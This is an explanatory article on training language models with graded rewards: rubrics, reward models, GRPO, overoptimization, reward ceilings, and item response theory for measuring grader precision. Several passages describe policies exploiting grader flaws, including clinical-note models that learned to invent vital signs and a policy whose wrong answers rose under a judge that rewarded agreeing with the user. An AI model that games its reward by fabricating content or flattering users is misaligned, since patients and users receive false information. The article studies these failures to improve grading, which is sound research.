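# Measuring quality differences among the best responses when training language models on graded rewards

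## How responses are graded during training, and what a ceiling is

A large language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it to answer questions usefully and follow instructions, in a stage called post-training. Much of this stage uses graded rewards. The model being trained, called the policy, produces several responses to a prompt. A grader, usually another model, gives each response a numerical score, the reward. Training then updates the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats with new prompts.

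A simple program can grade arithmetic or code by checking whether the answer matches the reference or the tests pass. No such program exists for medical advice or essays, so the reward only approximates true quality, meaning how good the response is by the standard the designers care about. The approximation can work well early in training and still fail later, because as the policy improves, its responses gather near the top of the grader's scale, where many graders give a good response and a better one the same score.

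### Three kinds of grader

The classic grader is a reward model fitted to human preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the recipe in three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. The preferences come in pairs. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn these choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the chance that response $a$ beats response $b$:

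$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Here $r$ is the score, and fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices likely. When two responses have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the scale has no natural zero or maximum. The reward model's weak point is its training data. In the setup that *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the pairs come from the policy before reinforcement learning, so they include few responses like those a much-improved policy writes.

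A second approach uses a capable language model, usually called a judge, to rate responses without any fitting. The judge gets the prompt and the response, sometimes with a reference answer, and returns a whole number from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to lie between 0 and 1. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) uses this approach as its standard baseline, with a 14-billion-parameter judge. The method is easy to set up, but it can give each response only one of ten possible rewards.

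The third grader is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt or one kind of task. Each criterion is a yes-or-no requirement, and a judge returns one verdict per criterion. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, put the contrast with a rating neatly: the judge answers "whether" rather than "how much". The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of all the weights:

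$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $v_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis should get in the first four hours. Two of its seven criteria are essential. The response must apply the standard dosing formula and recommend about 150 mEq. Three more are important, including an explanation of why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. One is optional, and the last is a pitfall, which is failing to mention the risks of overcorrection. In the paper's experiments, essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9, with pitfalls worded so that a response earns the credit by avoiding them. The weights for this question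 therefore add up to 5.3. A response that misses only one essential criterion scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. A response that misses only the optional criterion scores 0.94, the highest possible score below 1.

Some rubrics depart from the formula. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, gives some faults negative weights, and *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) totals credits and penalties separately for that reason. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which combines the second and third kinds of grader. This method gave their best results overall.

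Gunjal and colleagues measured how much the rubric itself contributes by training a 7-billion-parameter policy under several graders and testing it on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations. The policy scored 23.9% when the judge gave a bare rating and 31.7% when the judge also had a reference answer. The hybrid reached 32.0% with rubrics that a language model wrote without seeing a reference answer, and 35.9% when the rubric writer had seen one. Explicit criteria and a reference answer each added about eight points, and the two together added twelve. HealthBench itself grades by rubric, which favors policies trained on rubrics, but Gunjal and colleagues also saw a gain, though a smaller one, on multiple-choice science questions.

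*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, describes replacing conventional reward models on hard-to-verify tasks with rubric-guided data and a judge that writes out its evaluation. The policy network itself acts as the judge.

### From rewards to a changed policy

The simplest way to use a grader is best-of-n selection, which changes no weights. The policy generates n responses, the grader scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Researchers like the method because it isolates the grader's influence, since the scores affect only which response is chosen.

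The most common training method in this line of work is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists GRPO or an extension of it for nine of nineteen methods. PPO, an older method, needs a second network about as large as the model being trained to estimate the expected reward, which is then compared with the reward a response actually receives. GRPO doesn't need that network, because it samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward.

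Suppose four responses earn rewards of 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. The average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.14. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The update raises the probability of every token in the last response and lowers the probability of every token in the first, while the two middle responses contribute nothing in either direction. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses per question, Gunjal and colleagues used 16, and *Rethinking Reward Supervision* used 4.

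Adding the same amount to all four rewards would not affect training, since the average would rise by the same amount. The policy therefore learns only from differences in the rewards that the grader gives within a group. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering* derives a design rule from this: rewards should vary whenever the responses differ in quality.

Most recipes add a brake. A policy that chases reward freely can drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. They measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: take responses from the current policy, compute for each the logarithm of how much more likely it is now than it was at the start, and average. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and training then maximizes

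$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{KL divergence from the starting policy}$$

The policy that maximizes this has a known form, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use as the base of their analysis. It multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. For any two responses to a prompt, this gives

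$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} \, e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}$$

with $\pi_0$ for the starting policy and $\pi$ for the trained one. With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds in favour of the better-scored response by about 7.4. Not everyone keeps the brake on. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports GRPO runs on HealthBench rubrics, with eight responses per prompt, in which the penalty was effectively off.

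### Overoptimization

The brake exists because researchers had often noticed that a policy pushed hard against a reward model ends up worse. Measuring this effect takes many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and defined its score as true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels and optimized a policy against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

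The gold score rose and then fell, while the small models' own scores kept rising. Two formulas describe the gold score in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, where the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, the gold score follows $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. For reinforcement learning, it follows $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. The constants α and β depend on the reward model (this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient). The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the gold score returns to its starting value. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

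Larger reward models and more preference data both raised the gold score. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty did not change the gold score reached at a given distance from the initial policy, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. They warned that other training settings might change this result.

They offered two explanations, and the second matters more here. Some of the optimization selects for noise in the reward model, which slows the gains without reversing them. They attributed the reversal mostly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model learns to score length and keeps rewarding it after longer answers have stopped being better.

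Later work has extended the finding. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much the decline can be postponed with more preference data. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak gold score under best-of-n. The peak grew very slowly, roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. If it were strictly proportional, the 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would yield about 40% more improvement. A plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well in several of their runs, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow.

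All three studies use a model in place of human judgment, so they don't cover cases where human labellers are mistaken about what is good.

### What a ceiling is

Once responses reach a reward ceiling, their quality can still improve without increasing the reward. This is the opposite of overoptimization, where the reward keeps rising but quality does not.

Suppose a patient on the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee, and a rubric with eight criteria is used to grade the response. The response should name the bleeding risk, advise against ibuprofen unless a doctor agrees, suggest paracetamol, list the warning signs of bleeding, say when to seek urgent care, ask about other medicines, avoid telling the patient to stop warfarin, and use plain language. Two answers meet all eight criteria, but the second adds that regular paracetamol can also strengthen warfarin's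 effect, so a patient who takes it for more than a few days should have a blood test. A pharmacist would readily prefer the second answer, but the rubric gives both a reward of 1.

A grader's ceiling is the level of quality above which it gives the same or nearly the same score to responses of different quality. The term comes from testing, where an exam on which half the class scores 100% can show who has passed but cannot rank the best students. The ceiling matters more as the policy improves, because a rubric that separates a weak policy's responses well may give nearly all of a stronger policy's responses full marks. A reward model has no obvious top mark, as rubrics and ratings do, but it can still give nearly equal scores to responses better than those it learned from, or rank them in the wrong order.

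The odds formula shows how a tie affects the policy. When $r(a) - r(b)$ is zero, the exponential equals one, and the two answers keep their starting odds. If the starting policy produced the plainer warfarin answer nine times as often as the fuller one, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward still does. GRPO also gives equal advantages to answers in the same group with equal rewards, so training reinforces or discourages both equally.

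Ties lower down the scale lose information in the same way, but they probably do less harm because training already moves the policy away from poor responses. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this, under simplifying assumptions, for graders that misjudge the best responses. They also point out that rubrics are prone to ties between excellent responses and merely great ones.

The two warfarin answers still differ in their text, and a ninth criterion about paracetamol would make the reward reflect that difference. But someone has to think of that criterion, the judge has to apply it correctly, and the policy must not learn to satisfy its wording with an empty sentence about blood tests. The question is whether graders can recover the differences that the reward misses among the best responses the policy can write, where those differences matter most for training.

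## Why errors among the best responses matter most

With rewards from 0 to 1 and β at 0.1, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the trained policy is about 22,000 times larger for a response with reward 1 than for one with reward 0. If the rewards of the starting policy's responses are spread evenly over that range, half of the trained policy's responses come from the 7% that the grader scored highest, and fewer than 1% come from the lower half. Mistakes in how the grader orders the lower half therefore affect only responses that the trained policy almost never writes.

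Zhang and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem, which also motivated their experiments with harder rubrics.

### The theorem

They describe a grader's errors with a function $f$ from true quality to reward. A response of true quality $q$ gets the reward $f(q)$, and a perfect grader has $f(q) = q$.

The theorem assumes that true quality is uniform on 0 to 1 among the starting policy's responses, and that $f$ preserves this distribution, so the rewards are also uniform on 0 to 1. The first assumption can be met by defining quality as a response's percentile, so that a response at 0.9 is better than 90% of what the starting policy writes. A policy's average quality is then its win rate against the starting policy. Under the second assumption, the grader may give high rewards to the wrong responses, but it must give out the same mix of rewards as a perfect grader would.

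The trained policy's average true quality is then

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\, w(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

where $u$ is a reward, $q(u)$ is the true quality of the response that receives it (the inverse of $f$), and $w(u)$ is its weight. This is a weighted average of true quality, and the weight grows exponentially with the reward. The KL divergence from the starting policy depends only on β and on how the rewards are distributed, and the second assumption fixes the distribution. So at a given β every grader moves the policy equally far, and only the quality of the result differs.

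Zhang and colleagues plotted win rate against KL divergence for graders that reverse the order within one band of responses and rank the rest correctly. The formula gives the following average quality for some of these graders, against 0.5 for the untrained policy:

| Grader | β = 0.5 (KL 0.15) | β = 0.1 (KL 1.30) | β = 0.02 (KL 2.91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks everything correctly | 0.657 | 0.900 | 0.980 |
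| Reverses the top 20% | 0.651 | 0.846 | 0.820 |
| Reverses the bottom 20% | 0.655 | 0.900 | 0.980 |
| Ranks only the top 40% correctly | 0.614 | 0.893 | 0.980 |
| Ranks only the top 10% correctly | 0.454 | 0.642 | 0.974 |

Reversing the order of the top 20% of responses does little harm under light optimization. As β shrinks, however, average quality peaks at 0.851 near β = 0.07 and then falls towards 0.8, the true quality of the response this grader scores highest. Reversing the bottom 20% makes no visible difference at β = 0.1 or below. For a band of any width $c$, the loss from reversing it at the top is exactly $e^{(1-c)/\beta}$ times the loss from reversing it at the bottom, or about 3,000 times for a fifth of the responses at β = 0.1.

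The last two rows are encouraging. They assume the grader reverses the order of all responses below the top share. No other ordering of those responses does worse, so the values are lower bounds. A grader that gets only the top 40% right still comes within 0.01 of a perfect one at β = 0.1. If it gets only the top 10% right, the policy needs much stronger optimization to get close.

### A ceiling gives a plateau

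The theorem does not cover graders with a ceiling. If a grader gives its top mark to a fifth of all responses, its rewards are no longer evenly spread, which breaks the second assumption. Best-of-n selection is easier to work out when there are ties, and it is a reasonable stand-in for exponential weighting. When Aouad and colleagues applied both methods to the same pools of 8,192 responses per prompt, peak quality grew with the amount of preference data in nearly the same way.

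Suppose again that true quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that three graders all rank the lower 80% of responses correctly. The first also ranks the top 20% correctly. The second gives the top 20% the same reward, and the system picks among tied responses at random. The third reverses the order of the top 20%.

With the correct grader, the expected quality of the selected response is $n/(n+1)$. With the tying grader, there is a chance of $0.8^n$ that no response falls in the top 20%, and the system then returns the best of $n$ responses from the lower 80%, with expected quality $0.8n/(n+1)$. Otherwise it returns a random response from the top 20%, with expected quality 0.9. Together these give

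$$0.9\,(1 - 0.8^n) + 0.8^n \cdot \frac{0.8\,n}{n+1}$$

The reversing grader selects the worst of the responses that fall in the top 20%, if there are any. Integrating over the highest reward in the sample gives

$$1.8\,(1 - 0.8^n) - \frac{n}{n+1}\,(1 - 2 \cdot 0.8^{n+1})$$

| Grader | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.800 | 0.941 | 0.985 | 1 |
| Ties the top 20% | 0.794 | 0.896 | 0.900 | 0.9 |
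| Reverses the top 20% | 0.787 | 0.851 | 0.815 | 0.8 |

At n = 4, the three graders give almost the same results. By n = 64, the ceiling has lowered expected quality by 0.085, and further samples add almost nothing, though they never make the result worse. With the reversing grader, expected quality peaks at 0.855 when n = 12 and falls with every additional sample.

This difference between a plateau and a decline holds well beyond the example. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the value of best-of-n through a curve $Q(u)$, the average true quality of responses at percentile $u$ of the grader's scores:

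$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n\, u^{n-1}\, du$$

As $n$ grows, the weight $n u^{n-1}$ concentrates near $u = 1$. At $n = 64$, about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. Gui and colleagues prove that $V$ never has more turning points than $Q$, so best-of-n can get worse with more samples only if $Q$ decreases somewhere. Ties make $Q$ flat, which can't cause a decline. A decline requires the grader to score worse responses above better ones, on average, over some stretch of its scale.

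Ties also limit how far selection can move the policy. Once every selected response comes from the tied top 20%, the result is the starting policy restricted to those responses, at a KL divergence of log 5, or 1.61. The standard best-of-n formula gives 3.17 at n = 64. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), which breaks ties at random in the same way, treats that formula as an upper bound. Plots of best-of-n quality against the formula will therefore overstate how far the policy has moved when the grader has a ceiling.

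### Quality has more than one dimension

The function $f$ gives equal rewards to responses of equal quality. Real graders don't do that. Two medical answers can be equally good overall while one is more complete and the other is clearer, and a rubric with more criteria about completeness will favor the first. Graders also respond to traits that have nothing to do with quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models this by splitting the reward into true acceptability $q$ and a spurious trait $s$:

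$$r = \alpha q + (1 - \alpha)\, s$$

If $q$ and $s$ are independent and both uniform on 0 to 1, the trait mostly wastes training effort that could have improved quality. The exponential weight splits into one factor for quality and one for the trait, and with α at 0.8 and β at 0.1, average quality is 0.875, compared with 0.900 for a perfect grader. The damage is worse when responses with more of the trait tend to have lower quality, and the paper gives a two-point example in which training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

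A ceiling makes this more likely to matter. Among responses with full marks for quality, any difference in reward comes from $s$. If $s$ is length, and longer answers in that group are as good as shorter ones, quality stays on the plateau. If the longer answers are worse on average, the grader tends to give higher rewards to worse answers, and quality declines. The 0.900 in the table is therefore probably optimistic for a real grader with a ceiling, because real ties are rarely exact.

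### Noise can produce the same curves

The theorem also assumes that the grader has no random error. If a grader is right on average but noisy, the quality of the best-of-n response can rise, level off or fall as n grows, depending on how often very large errors occur. Gui and colleagues show this for scores that are the sum of a bounded quality and independent noise. With Gaussian noise, quality keeps improving towards that of the best possible response. With Laplace noise, whose extreme values are more common, it levels off below the best. With still heavier tails, the highest scores eventually go to responses with very large errors, and quality falls back to the starting average.

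*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) had reported this pattern in simulations with up to 65,536 samples. True quality rose throughout when the error was normally distributed, but never rose significantly above zero when the error came from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution. A plateau in a training curve is weak evidence of ties, because Laplace noise produces a plateau even when there are no ties.

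Even Gaussian noise is dangerous if it is larger for bad responses. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Let correct responses have mean score $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and incorrect ones $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct responses score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy rises at first and later falls. The incorrect side catches up at roughly

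$$n^\star = e^{k^2/2}, \qquad k = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, $n^\star$ is about 7. Lowering the larger standard deviation to 1.25 raises $n^\star$ to about 3,000, so a modest difference in spread determines whether anyone will notice the problem.

Real graders sometimes score the wrong responses highest. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 pairings of model and task, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than the average response. With Eurus-RM-7B, the highest-scoring of n responses was correct most often at n = 2, and correctness had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. For three other reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, picking the highest-scoring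 response was worse than picking at random.

These results support the theory only in part. Ranking accuracy over all responses predicted the failures almost as well as accuracy at the top did, so the graders that failed at the top were mostly poor graders in general. However, pools of 32 responses are too small to show much about the top 1%. Yano and colleagues used 10,000 responses per problem and found that incorrect responses often had a larger spread than correct ones, and that accuracy fell at large n in some settings.

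### Bad responses with top scores

The weight in the formula depends on the reward a response receives, not on its true quality. Reversing the order of the bottom 20% has little effect on average quality because those responses still get low rewards. An error that gives bad responses high rewards does much more damage. If the grader swaps the bottom 1% with the top 1% and ranks everything else correctly, only 2% of the responses have the wrong reward, but average quality falls from 0.900 to 0.806 at β = 0.1, and from 0.980 to 0.590 at β = 0.02.

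In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) produced this failure with clinical notes. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, using a judge that scored completeness. The rubric rewarded documented vital signs, so the judge overrated notes with invented ones. Before training, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. A stronger model revised the rubric after seeing eight labelled notes from the untrained model, but so few notes rarely include the problem. After 128 training updates, the share had risen to 19.8%, and quality, as rated by a stronger reference model, had fallen from 0.651 to 0.563.

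When the eight notes came mostly from a policy already optimized against the judge, with extra weight on its rarer outputs, the share of notes with invented vital signs ended at 1.0% and quality at 0.658. The quality scores call for some caution because the reference model stood in for physicians, but the rise in invented vital signs is hard to dismiss. In a simpler test, where the exponentially weighted policy could be computed exactly, a judge told to reward agreement with the user raised the rate of wrong answers from 3.1% to 37.7%.

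Exponential weighting describes the endpoint of optimization, but training may stop well before reaching it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, change the model during training, using a simplified policy and exact gradients. A response influences each update in proportion to its current probability times its advantage. Responses that the grader scores below the starting average generally lose probability, so their exact rewards matter little, which agrees with the theorem.

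The two analyses differ on the middle of the scale. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre response that the policy writes often can gain probability before a much better response that it writes rarely, and can stall training for an arbitrarily long time. In that case, scoring the mediocre response too low speeds up training. In their analysis, overrated responses also have little influence if they are rare enough, but the bound on how rare they must be tightens exponentially as training continues. In the clinical runs, which used a different method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, a rate of 1.6% was evidently high enough for overrated responses to matter.

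### When the rest of the scale matters

Under light optimization, the advantage of ranking the best responses correctly nearly disappears. At β = 0.5, reversing the top 20% hurts the policy only five times as much as reversing the bottom 20%, and both effects are tiny. A grader that ranks only the top 10% correctly and reverses the rest leaves the policy at 0.454, which is worse than no training. Most of the trained policy's responses still come from outside the top 10%, so the grader has to rank those correctly too.

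*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) has some evidence on this from medical questions. It compares policies trained on a standard rubric and a redesigned one at four strengths of the KL penalty. The redesigned rubric's policy led in appropriateness by 10.8 points with no penalty, 11.1 at a coefficient of 0.005, 20.1 at 0.01 and 4.3 at 0.04. At the strongest penalty, it scored 53.6, about the same as the untrained model's 54.1. The jump at 0.01 doesn't fit the idea that more optimization always widens the gap, but a better rubric can't help much when training barely changes the policy.

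Average percentile can also be the wrong goal. Moving a response from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises the average as much as moving one from the 98th to the 99th, even if the response at the 1st percentile tells a patient to double a dose of warfarin. At β = 0.5, the worst 1% of the starting policy's responses still make up 0.3% of the trained policy's output under a perfect grader. If a few dangerous responses cause most of the harm, the grader needs to separate them from the merely poor ones. Giving them rewards far below zero would make them much rarer, but the theorem's second assumption rules out such rewards.

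The theorem's percentiles all refer to the starting policy, but the range of the best responses shifts during training. At β = 0.1, half of the trained policy's responses fall in the starting policy's top 7%. If training continues from there, such responses become typical, and the grader has to distinguish among responses that the starting policy almost never produced. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) extend Zhang and colleagues' argument to this case. They conclude that the grader has to stay accurate among the best responses throughout training, because refining a rubric once beforehand cannot account for how the policy's responses will shift.

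## How a test's precision changes along the scale: item response theory

When the best responses keep improving, a single accuracy figure for a grader is of little use, because the grader may separate responses well at one level of quality and hardly at all at another. Exam designers face the same problem when students differ widely in ability, and they handle it with item response theory, a family of statistical models for the chance that an examinee answers a given question correctly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, trace its foundations to work in the 1960s by Georg Rasch and by Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick. Most large international school assessments, including PISA, now use it.

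The theory applies to rubrics with little change. The response replaces the examinee, each criterion replaces a question (or "item"), and the response's true quality replaces the examinee's ability.

### The two-parameter model

In the two-parameter model, a response of quality $q$ meets a criterion with probability

$$P(q) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(q - b)}}$$

The difficulty $b$ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination $a$ sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. With $a$ = 1.5 and $b$ = 0, a response of quality −1 meets the criterion 18% of the time, one of quality 1 meets it 82% of the time, and one of quality 3 meets it 99% of the time. If $a$ is 1 for every criterion, the model is called the Rasch model. It has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, with the criterion's difficulty in place of the opponent's score.

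Only the difference between $q$ and $b$ matters, so we can choose the scale's zero and unit freely. By convention, they are set so that the examinees have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If we treat the starting policy's responses as the examinees and their quality is normally distributed, only about one in 740 exceeds quality 3. But training moves the policy up this scale quickly. With a perfect grader and β at 0.1, half of the trained policy's responses lie above 1.48.

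The model makes three assumptions. A single number, $q$, represents everything about a response that affects its chance of meeting each criterion. That chance rises with $q$. Among responses of equal quality, the verdicts are independent, so meeting one criterion doesn't make a response more likely to meet another.

Rubrics satisfy these assumptions only roughly. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, 2026) fitted a model of this kind to verdicts on medical, scientific and general prompts, to use the estimated quality as the reward. As one check, they hid a verdict and predicted it from the response's other verdicts. Given one response that met the hidden criterion and one that did not, the prediction was higher for the one that met it 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the criteria share a common quality, but much of each verdict depends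 on something else.

The second assumption fails when a criterion is wrong. If a medical rubric requires an outdated dose, good responses will miss that criterion more often than mediocre ones. The assumption can also fail when criteria conflict, as when a rubric requires both a full list of warning signs and brevity.

The sodium bicarbonate rubric described earlier probably violates the third assumption. One of its criteria requires the standard dosing formula and another requires the dose that the formula yields, so a response that meets the first will usually meet the second. Yazdani and colleagues measured the dependence between pairs of verdicts and found that the fitted quality explained 73% to 85% of it, depending on the dataset. The remaining dependence was concentrated in pairs of criteria with similar wording. The model fits reasonably well for such a simple one, but a rubric with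 many near-duplicate criteria is less precise than the formulas below imply.

### How much a verdict reveals

A verdict is useful for measuring quality if a small change in quality would noticeably change the chance of a pass. The slope of the curve above is $aP(1-P)$, so that is how fast the chance rises. A verdict also varies by luck, with variance $P(1-P)$. Fisher information is the squared slope divided by the variance:

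$$I(q) = \frac{[aP(1-P)]^2}{P(1-P)} = a^2 P(1-P)$$

A criterion's information peaks at $a^2/4$ when the quality equals the difficulty, and it falls towards zero in both directions. If nearly every response at some quality level meets the criterion, or nearly every one misses it, the verdict is predictable and provides little information.

When verdicts are independent, the information from several criteria simply adds up. The standard error of the estimated quality is then

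$$SE(q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{I(q)}}$$

as Tan (2024), in *Evaluating assessment via item response theory utilizing information function with R*, sets out. Duplicates break the addition. If ten criteria are really five pairs that always receive matching verdicts, the rubric has the information of five criteria.

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, each with $a$ = 1.5 and $b$ = 0. At quality 0, each criterion gives information of 0.5625, for a total of 5.6 and a standard error of 0.42. That is usually precise enough to separate a typical response from one a standard deviation better. At quality 3, each criterion gives only 0.024, for a total of 0.24 and a standard error of 2.0, which is twice the standard deviation of the starting policy's responses.

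This doesn't depend on the exact shape of the curve. Yazdani and colleagues use the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic one, and when the two are matched in steepness, the normal curve gives a total of 0.28 at quality 3.

Sharper criteria make the problem worse. Doubling the discrimination to 3 quadruples the information at quality 0, but at quality 3 it cuts the information per criterion from 0.024 to 0.001. Halving the discrimination to 0.75 raises the information at quality 3 to 0.049. A vague criterion such as "explains the risk clearly" may therefore still help distinguish good responses when a specific one such as "names the bleeding risk" no longer does, provided the judge applies both equally well.

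Classical test theory, the older approach, hides this decline. It summarizes a test by its reliability, the share of the variance in total scores that comes from real differences between examinees. Suppose half of a policy's responses have quality −1 and half have quality 1. The ten-criterion rubric then has a reliability of 0.87. If training moves both halves up by three units, to 2 and 4, the same rubric's reliability drops to 0.17, even though the gap between the halves hasn't changed. Someone who had validated the rubric only on the starting policy's responses would still have concluded that it was excellent.

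### Why full marks reveal so little

Maximum likelihood, the usual way to estimate quality from verdicts, picks the quality that makes the observed verdicts most probable. With ten identical criteria, that is the quality at which $P(q)$ equals the share of criteria met. The estimate is 0.56 for a response that meets seven of the ten, 0.92 for eight and 1.46 for nine.

For ten out of ten the method breaks down. The chance of full marks is $P(q)^{10}$, which keeps rising with quality and never reaches a maximum:

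| Quality | Chance of full marks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.98 |

The likelihood of full marks keeps rising with quality, so the maximum-likelihood estimate for a response that gets them is infinite. The standard error of 2.0 at quality 3 is not a literal error bar, because nine in ten responses at that level get full marks and so have no finite estimate.

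Full marks rule out poor responses: a response of quality 2 is about 630 times as likely to get them as one of quality 0. But a response of quality 3 is only 1.5 times as likely to get them as one of quality 2, and no response, however good, is more than 1.12 times as likely to get them as one of quality 3.

Statisticians usually avoid the infinite estimate by using a prior, an assumption about how quality is distributed, made before seeing the verdicts. The estimate is the quality that best balances the prior against the verdicts. Yazdani and colleagues prove that a normal prior always gives a single finite estimate. *Customizable Bayesian adaptive testing with Python* (2026) notes that with a flat prior, which treats all values as equally plausible, the method reduces to maximum likelihood.

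When a response gets full marks, its finite estimate comes largely from the prior. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a response that meets all ten criteria gets an estimate of 1.48. The estimate rises to 2.18 with a standard deviation of 2 and to 2.62 with 3. A normal prior with standard deviation σ adds $1/\sigma^2$ to the information, so with σ = 1 the total at quality 3 rises from 0.24 to 1.24. About four fifths of that total comes from the prior, an assumption about responses in general, rather than from grading this response.

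A prior also can't break ties. All the responses in a GRPO group are graded on the same criteria, so all those with full marks get the same estimate, whatever the prior. Take two responses of quality 2 and 3. The first gets full marks with probability 0.62 and the second with probability 0.90, so both do with probability 0.55. Including ties at lower scores, they get the same reward 58% of the time. The better response gets the higher reward 35% of the time, and the worse one does 7% of the time.

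If every response in the data meets a criterion, the criterion's difficulty has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate either, because a lower difficulty would always fit better. We cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether such a saturated criterion is slightly too easy for the current policy or far too easy.

### What harder criteria add

New weights for the same ten criteria would not help, because a response with full marks gets the maximum under any set of weights. Yazdani and colleagues also prove more generally that, for any way of turning the verdicts into a single number, the squared rate at which that number's average rises with quality, divided by the number's variance, can't exceed the Fisher information. When all criteria have the same discrimination, as here, the plain average already reaches this limit in the logistic model, so more precision at the top has to come from different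 verdicts.

Replacing three of the ten criteria with ones of difficulty 3 has a large effect. The table gives the total information, with the standard error in brackets:

| Quality | Ten criteria at difficulty 0 | Seven at difficulty 0, three at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.63 (0.42) | 4.01 (0.50) |
| 1 | 3.36 (0.55) | 2.65 (0.61) |
| 2 | 1.02 (0.99) | 1.72 (0.76) |
| 3 | 0.24 (2.02) | 1.86 (0.73) |
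| 4 | 0.06 (4.24) | 1.05 (0.98) |

The test loses some precision around quality 0, where an improving policy writes fewer and fewer of its responses. For the pair of responses at qualities 2 and 3, the chance that both get full marks drops from 0.55 to 0.0005. The better response now scores higher 72% of the time, ties 20% of the time and scores lower 8% of the time.

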